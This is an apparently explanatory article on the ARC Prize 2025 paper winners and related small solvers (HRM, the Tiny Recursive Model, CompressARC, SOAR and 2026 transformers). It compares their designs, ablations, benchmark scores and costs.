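HRM's training data for ARC-AGI-1 consisted of 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks that Wang and colleagues then used to score it. Training on the evaluation tasks is not leakage, because HRM saw their demonstration pairs, which every solver is allowed to study, but never the correct outputs for the test inputs. HRM's 32% score on hidden tasks confirms that the method does not depend on published answers.

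When ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, it still scored 31%. ARC Prize concludes that HRM is essentially test-time training without pretraining. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it learned general reasoning skills from 1,000 tasks and applied them to new ones. NVARC adjusts a trained model to each new puzzle, whereas HRM starts untrained and learns all the puzzles it will face at the same time. ARC Prize describes this training as writing a small program for each task into the weights.

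The conclusion that learning from other tasks matters little is less well supported. Removing the other 560 tasks lowered the score by 10 points, which is a quarter of the score and twice the gap ARC Prize found for the hierarchy. The 400 remaining tasks could also still help each other. To rule that out, ARC Prize would have had to train a separate model on each task, which it didn't have time to do. It guessed that the result would be close to the 21% that Liao and Gu got with CompressARC, which trains a new network for every puzzle. If that guess is right, about half of HRM's 41% came from training on other tasks.

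Later work also suggests that training on other tasks is useful. *How to Train Your HRM* compares three ways to use training time: pretraining on public tasks, fine-tuning on training and evaluation tasks together, and training a specialised model for each task. Pretraining gave early gains that did not always last. Fine-tuning on all tasks together worked best, and the best split of test-time compute gave it at least twice as much as the specialised models.

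Augmentation was also important, but HRM needed far less than Wang and colleagues had used. It did nearly as well with 300 versions of each task as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within about 4% of the best result. The versions helped mostly in training, as a model trained on many of them performed almost as well when ARC Prize reduced the number of votes.

The identifier remains the main limit on what HRM can do. A trained HRM has no identifier for a new puzzle and no way to read its demonstrations, however simple the rule is. The HRM team told ARC Prize that in earlier versions they had instead shown the model the demonstration pairs along with the test input, as people see them. This worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but identifiers did much better on the small official set. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

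## The Tiny Recursive Model and the other prize-winning papers

The $50,000 first prize for papers at ARC Prize 2025 went to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified version of HRM. ARC Prize received 90 papers, up from 47 in 2024. Judges gave each paper 0 to 5 points on each of six equally weighted criteria, listed by Chollet and colleagues: accuracy on the leaderboard, universality, progress towards 85%, theory, completeness and novelty. Every paper had to describe a working Kaggle entry, but the entry's accuracy counted for at most 5 of the 30 points.

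### How TRM works

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, developed TRM. Like HRM, it receives one input grid and a puzzle identifier, but no demonstration pairs. It has a single small network f, which works with the question x, the current answer y and a working state z. Each of these holds 512 numbers per cell. *Less is More* describes one pass as follows:

1. The network updates the working state six times: z ← f(x + y + z).
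2. It updates the answer once: y ← f(y + z).
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times in total.
4. The program reads a complete grid from y, and a number that predicts whether this grid is correct.
5. As in HRM, training adjusts the weights after every pass, and the next pass starts from the current y and z, for up to 16 passes.

In the invented task from the first section, x represents the 4 by 4 grid with the green cell, together with the code for the task. The answer y starts the same for every puzzle. After one cycle of steps 1 and 2, y might represent a grid with only two of the three correct cells green. The next cycle starts from this draft and can add the third. The network can perform both steps because x is part of the sum only in step 1, which is enough to distinguish them.

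Each pass uses the network 21 times, so 16 passes use it 336 times. That makes a two-layer network behave somewhat like one with 672 layers.

### What TRM changed in HRM

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the changes on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudokus with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM 87.4%. The last column shows TRM's score when it kept HRM's version of one part.

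| HRM | TRM | Reason for the change | TRM with HRM's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces errors back through the last two network calls | Traces them back through a full cycle of seven | HRM's shortcut assumes that the states have stopped changing, which is unlikely after so few updates | 56.5% |
| Four layers per network | Two layers | Larger networks overfit the small training set | 79.5% |
| Separate networks for the two states | One network | The presence of x already distinguishes the two jobs | 82.4% |
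| Two halting numbers, which require an extra pass in training | One number | It saves the extra pass | 86.1% |

TRM also averages its weights over recent training steps. Without this averaging, it solved 79.9%. With only two cycles of two z-updates per pass, it solved 73.7%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau did not repeat most of the ablations on ARC, so it is uncertain how much of this applies there. The only comparison available for both kinds of puzzle is between attention and fixed learned connections. Attention is the part of a transformer that calculates, for each input, how strongly the cells should influence one another. Replacing it with fixed learned connections raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4% but lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%.

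TRM's training is also unstable. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained it twice on Sudoku with a slightly modified recipe, and the final models scored 70.0% and 84.6%. The TRM paper gives only one score per variant, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 31-point gain from tracing errors through a full cycle is probably real.

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that two is the natural number of states. Without y, the model would have to store its answer in z, and splitting z into more states has no obvious benefit. TRM solved 71.9% of the Sudokus with one state and 77.6% with seven.

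Glass and colleagues think the second state helps for a different reason: y changes slowly, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training puzzles. They built a model with a single state s, in which each of the 512 numbers per cell changes at its own fixed rate a:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x)

(The full rule also rescales s before each use.) At a = 1, a number is replaced by the network's latest output, and at a = 1/49 it barely changes. The program reads the answer only from the slower half. At its best, this model solved 92.1% of the Sudokus, compared with 88.3% for TRM in the same experiment. When every rate was 1, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. That supports the idea that slow change matters more than having two states.

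### TRM's scores on ARC

TRM's best-known scores, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, are Jolicoeur-Martineau's own results on the public evaluation sets. Each took about three days of training on four H100 GPUs. An independent reproduction in alphaXiv's *TRM Model for ARC-AGI-1* reached 43.0%.

ARC Prize also trained TRM and reported scores of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.76 per task and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10 per task. These prices work out to $4.40 and about $34 per solved task, so TRM was cheaper than HRM on ARC-AGI-2 but far more expensive than NVARC. As with HRM, the prices presumably include training.

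It is unclear whether these scores are from hidden tasks. ARC Prize released models for the public sets, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists only the public 7.8% for TRM, with a total cost of $252. But the price on ARC-AGI-1 fits the semi-private set better. At $1.76 per task, a run would cost $176 for the 100 semi-private tasks or $704 for the 400 public ones. The higher figure would be odd, because TRM trains on fewer tasks for ARC-AGI-1 than for ARC-AGI-2, where the run cost $252.

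The 7 million parameter figure covers only TRM's network. TRM also learns a 512-number identifier for every augmented version of every task. For ARC-AGI-2, with 1,280 tasks and about 1,000 versions of each, the identifiers add roughly 650 million numbers, though the model uses only one identifier at a time.

### Voting, identifiers and repetition

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the model that ARC Prize had trained. They tested it on the 400 public evaluation tasks and counted only its first answer, although the official rules allow two.

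TRM solved 29.25% of the puzzles with a single answer to the original puzzle, and 40.00% with voting over 1,000 augmented versions of each. Voting on this scale is practical because TRM fills in all cells of a grid at once. An answer took 32 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 4.2 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model that writes its answer piece by piece. Llama solved about 2% after simple fine-tuning, but it had no test-time training, so this result is a poor guide to what language models can do.

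With a wrong or blank puzzle identifier, TRM solved nothing, as its HRM-style design implies.

The model reached most of its accuracy in the first recursion step, solving 38.25% after one step, 40.50% after four, and the same after six. These steps appear to be the updates of z, which ARC Prize's version makes four times per cycle instead of six. If so, the result provides little information about the 16 passes.

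Extra passes do help on Sudoku, at least in the single-state model. Glass and colleagues trained it with up to 16 passes, and it solved 85.1% of the puzzles with 8 passes, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64.

### TRM in the Kaggle contest

In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) estimates that the Tiny Recursive Model's original training recipe needs 32 times the computing available in the contest. Training takes four times as long as a contest run and uses GPUs about eight times as fast as the contest's.

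McGovern therefore did most of the training beforehand, in 48 hours on four H100s. The model scored 10% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, which McGovern attributes to luck in training. During the contest run, the program created identifiers for the hidden tasks and trained the model for another 12,500 steps on their demonstration pairs. The model then scored 6.67% on the semi-private set, equivalent to eight of the 120 tasks.

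Two attempts to improve the starting model failed. One used more data and twice as many rounds of training, and scored 4.25%. The other trained for much longer on just 230 hard tasks and scored 1.27%. McGovern had ten unused public tasks for checking these models before submission, too few to be informative.

When McGovern trained only the identifiers and left the network unchanged, the score was close to zero. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that an identifier may work like a stored program that the shared network interprets. If the network were a general interpreter, learning a new identifier should be enough to solve a new puzzle. However, McGovern's model had learned from the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so it may have lacked operations that ARC-AGI-2 requires.

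### CompressARC: one network per puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) won third prize. It describes CompressARC, which trains a new 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle. The network starts from random weights and learns only from that puzzle's grids, including the test input.

The method assumes that the shortest description of a puzzle will use its rule. The known grids of the invented task have 52 cells. With ten possible colours, listing them takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per cell, or 173 bits. Someone who knows the rule needs to list only the 34 input cells, which takes 113 bits plus the length of the rule. The missing output grid adds nothing to the description, so the program can fill it with whatever the rule predicts.

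CompressARC does not search for written rules. Its network turns random numbers into colour probabilities for all the grids, and training adjusts both the network and the distribution of the random numbers to minimise

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term measures how much information about the puzzle the random numbers must carry, and is zero if they are pure noise. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. A cell needs 1 bit if the network gives its true colour a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits at 99%.

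The formula leaves out the length of the network's weights, which would take far more space than a typical puzzle, so CompressARC is only loosely a search for the shortest description.

Liao and Gu's network has a lot of built-in knowledge, even without pretraining. They designed it to treat rotated, mirrored and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to guide this design. A standard image network, trained on only the demonstration pairs of each puzzle, solved 0.75% of the puzzles.

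CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles, which Chollet and colleagues report as a range of 20–34%. The 20% is the better measure, because the training puzzles influenced the design. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4%. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming GPU, more than the 12 GPU-minutes per task that the contest allowed.

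### SOAR: learning from failed programs

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) won second prize for a system called SOAR. A language model writes 3,000 Python programs for each task, and SOAR runs them on the demonstration inputs. The model then makes 3,000 attempts to revise the programs, using their errors as feedback. SOAR chooses the answer by a vote among all 6,000 programs, giving more weight to those that got more demonstrations right.

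SOAR then fine-tunes the model on its own attempts, including the failures. If the model's program for the invented task wrongly colours the whole column, it is still a correct solution to a different puzzle whose outputs are the ones the program produced. SOAR adds this new puzzle and its solution to the training data.

SOAR solved 52% of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation tasks, according to its paper. ARC Prize describes it as raising performance "up to 52%". Chollet and colleagues write of an improvement "by up to 52%", but the figure is the total score, not the gain. Without fine-tuning, search solved 14 to 26% of the tasks, depending on the model. Four rounds of learning from SOAR's own attempts added 10 to 19 points, and test-time training added another 3 to 5.

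The method did not transfer well to ARC-AGI-2 within the contest limits. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from Trelis, reports a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set after three months of work by McGovern and Lewis Hemens. Their best run made 96 attempts per task, compared with SOAR's 6,000. They also had few good examples to train on, because even strong commercial models had written fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. With so little compute, writing more programs was more useful than revising old ones.

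The five runners-up were Joffe and Eliasmith (vector symbolic algebras), Berman (plain-English solutions evolved through repeated revision), Pang (an evolving library of Python programs), Guichard and colleagues (neural cellular automata) and Ho and colleagues (a long-term memory for language models). Berman's system scored 29.4% and Pang's scored 26.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, far higher than any of the three winning methods. Both systems relied on Grok 4, a commercial model that contest entries could not use.

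### Small solvers in 2026

By their own measurements, several developers matched or beat TRM's scores on public tasks in 2026. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, and *arc tiny transformer models* describe small transformers without TRM's recursion. ARM, by Marcel Siegert, is a variant of TRM, and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) is a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly.

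| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM (2025) | 44.6% | 7.8% | $252 for ARC-AGI-2 |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | $0.67 for ARC-AGI-1 |
| 50-million-parameter transformer | 47.75% | – | – |
| ARM | 40.3% | – | $3 |
| Single-state model of Glass and colleagues | 50.0% | 8.3% | – |
| URM | 53.8% | 16.0% | – |
| AlexNot | – | 13.33% | $0.000035 per task |

Mvakde's result suggests that TRM's recursion is not necessary for its ARC-AGI-1 score. Mvakde's transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. Its total cost was less than 1/250 that of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-1 run, even on the lower estimate of $176 for that run. In an earlier version of the post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, mvakde attributes the savings mainly to far fewer augmentations and faster training methods. More varied data and eight layers instead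 of four raised the score.

With a single answer and no test-time training, the 50-million-parameter transformer solved 9% of the tasks. With test-time training, 128 augmented candidates and two attempts, it solved 47.75%, and three separately trained copies together reached 51.50%. It is unclear how much each of these changes contributed.

URM has the highest scores in the table, and they count only one attempt per test input. But Glass and colleagues point out that it has twice as many layers as their model and trained for twice as many rounds, so its lead may not come from a better design.

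The cheapest solver is AlexNot, the program without a neural network that Case and Danger also combined with NVARC. Pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide its search, and it attempts all 240 contest tasks in under five minutes on Kaggle's machine. A solved task costs about $0.00026, roughly 1/3,000 of NVARC's $0.83, but this assumes a price of only 0.42 cents per CPU-hour. Case and Danger call its 13.33% score comparable to the top three private scores of 2025. The comparison favors AlexNot because its score comes from public tasks, which developers can study while designing a solver.
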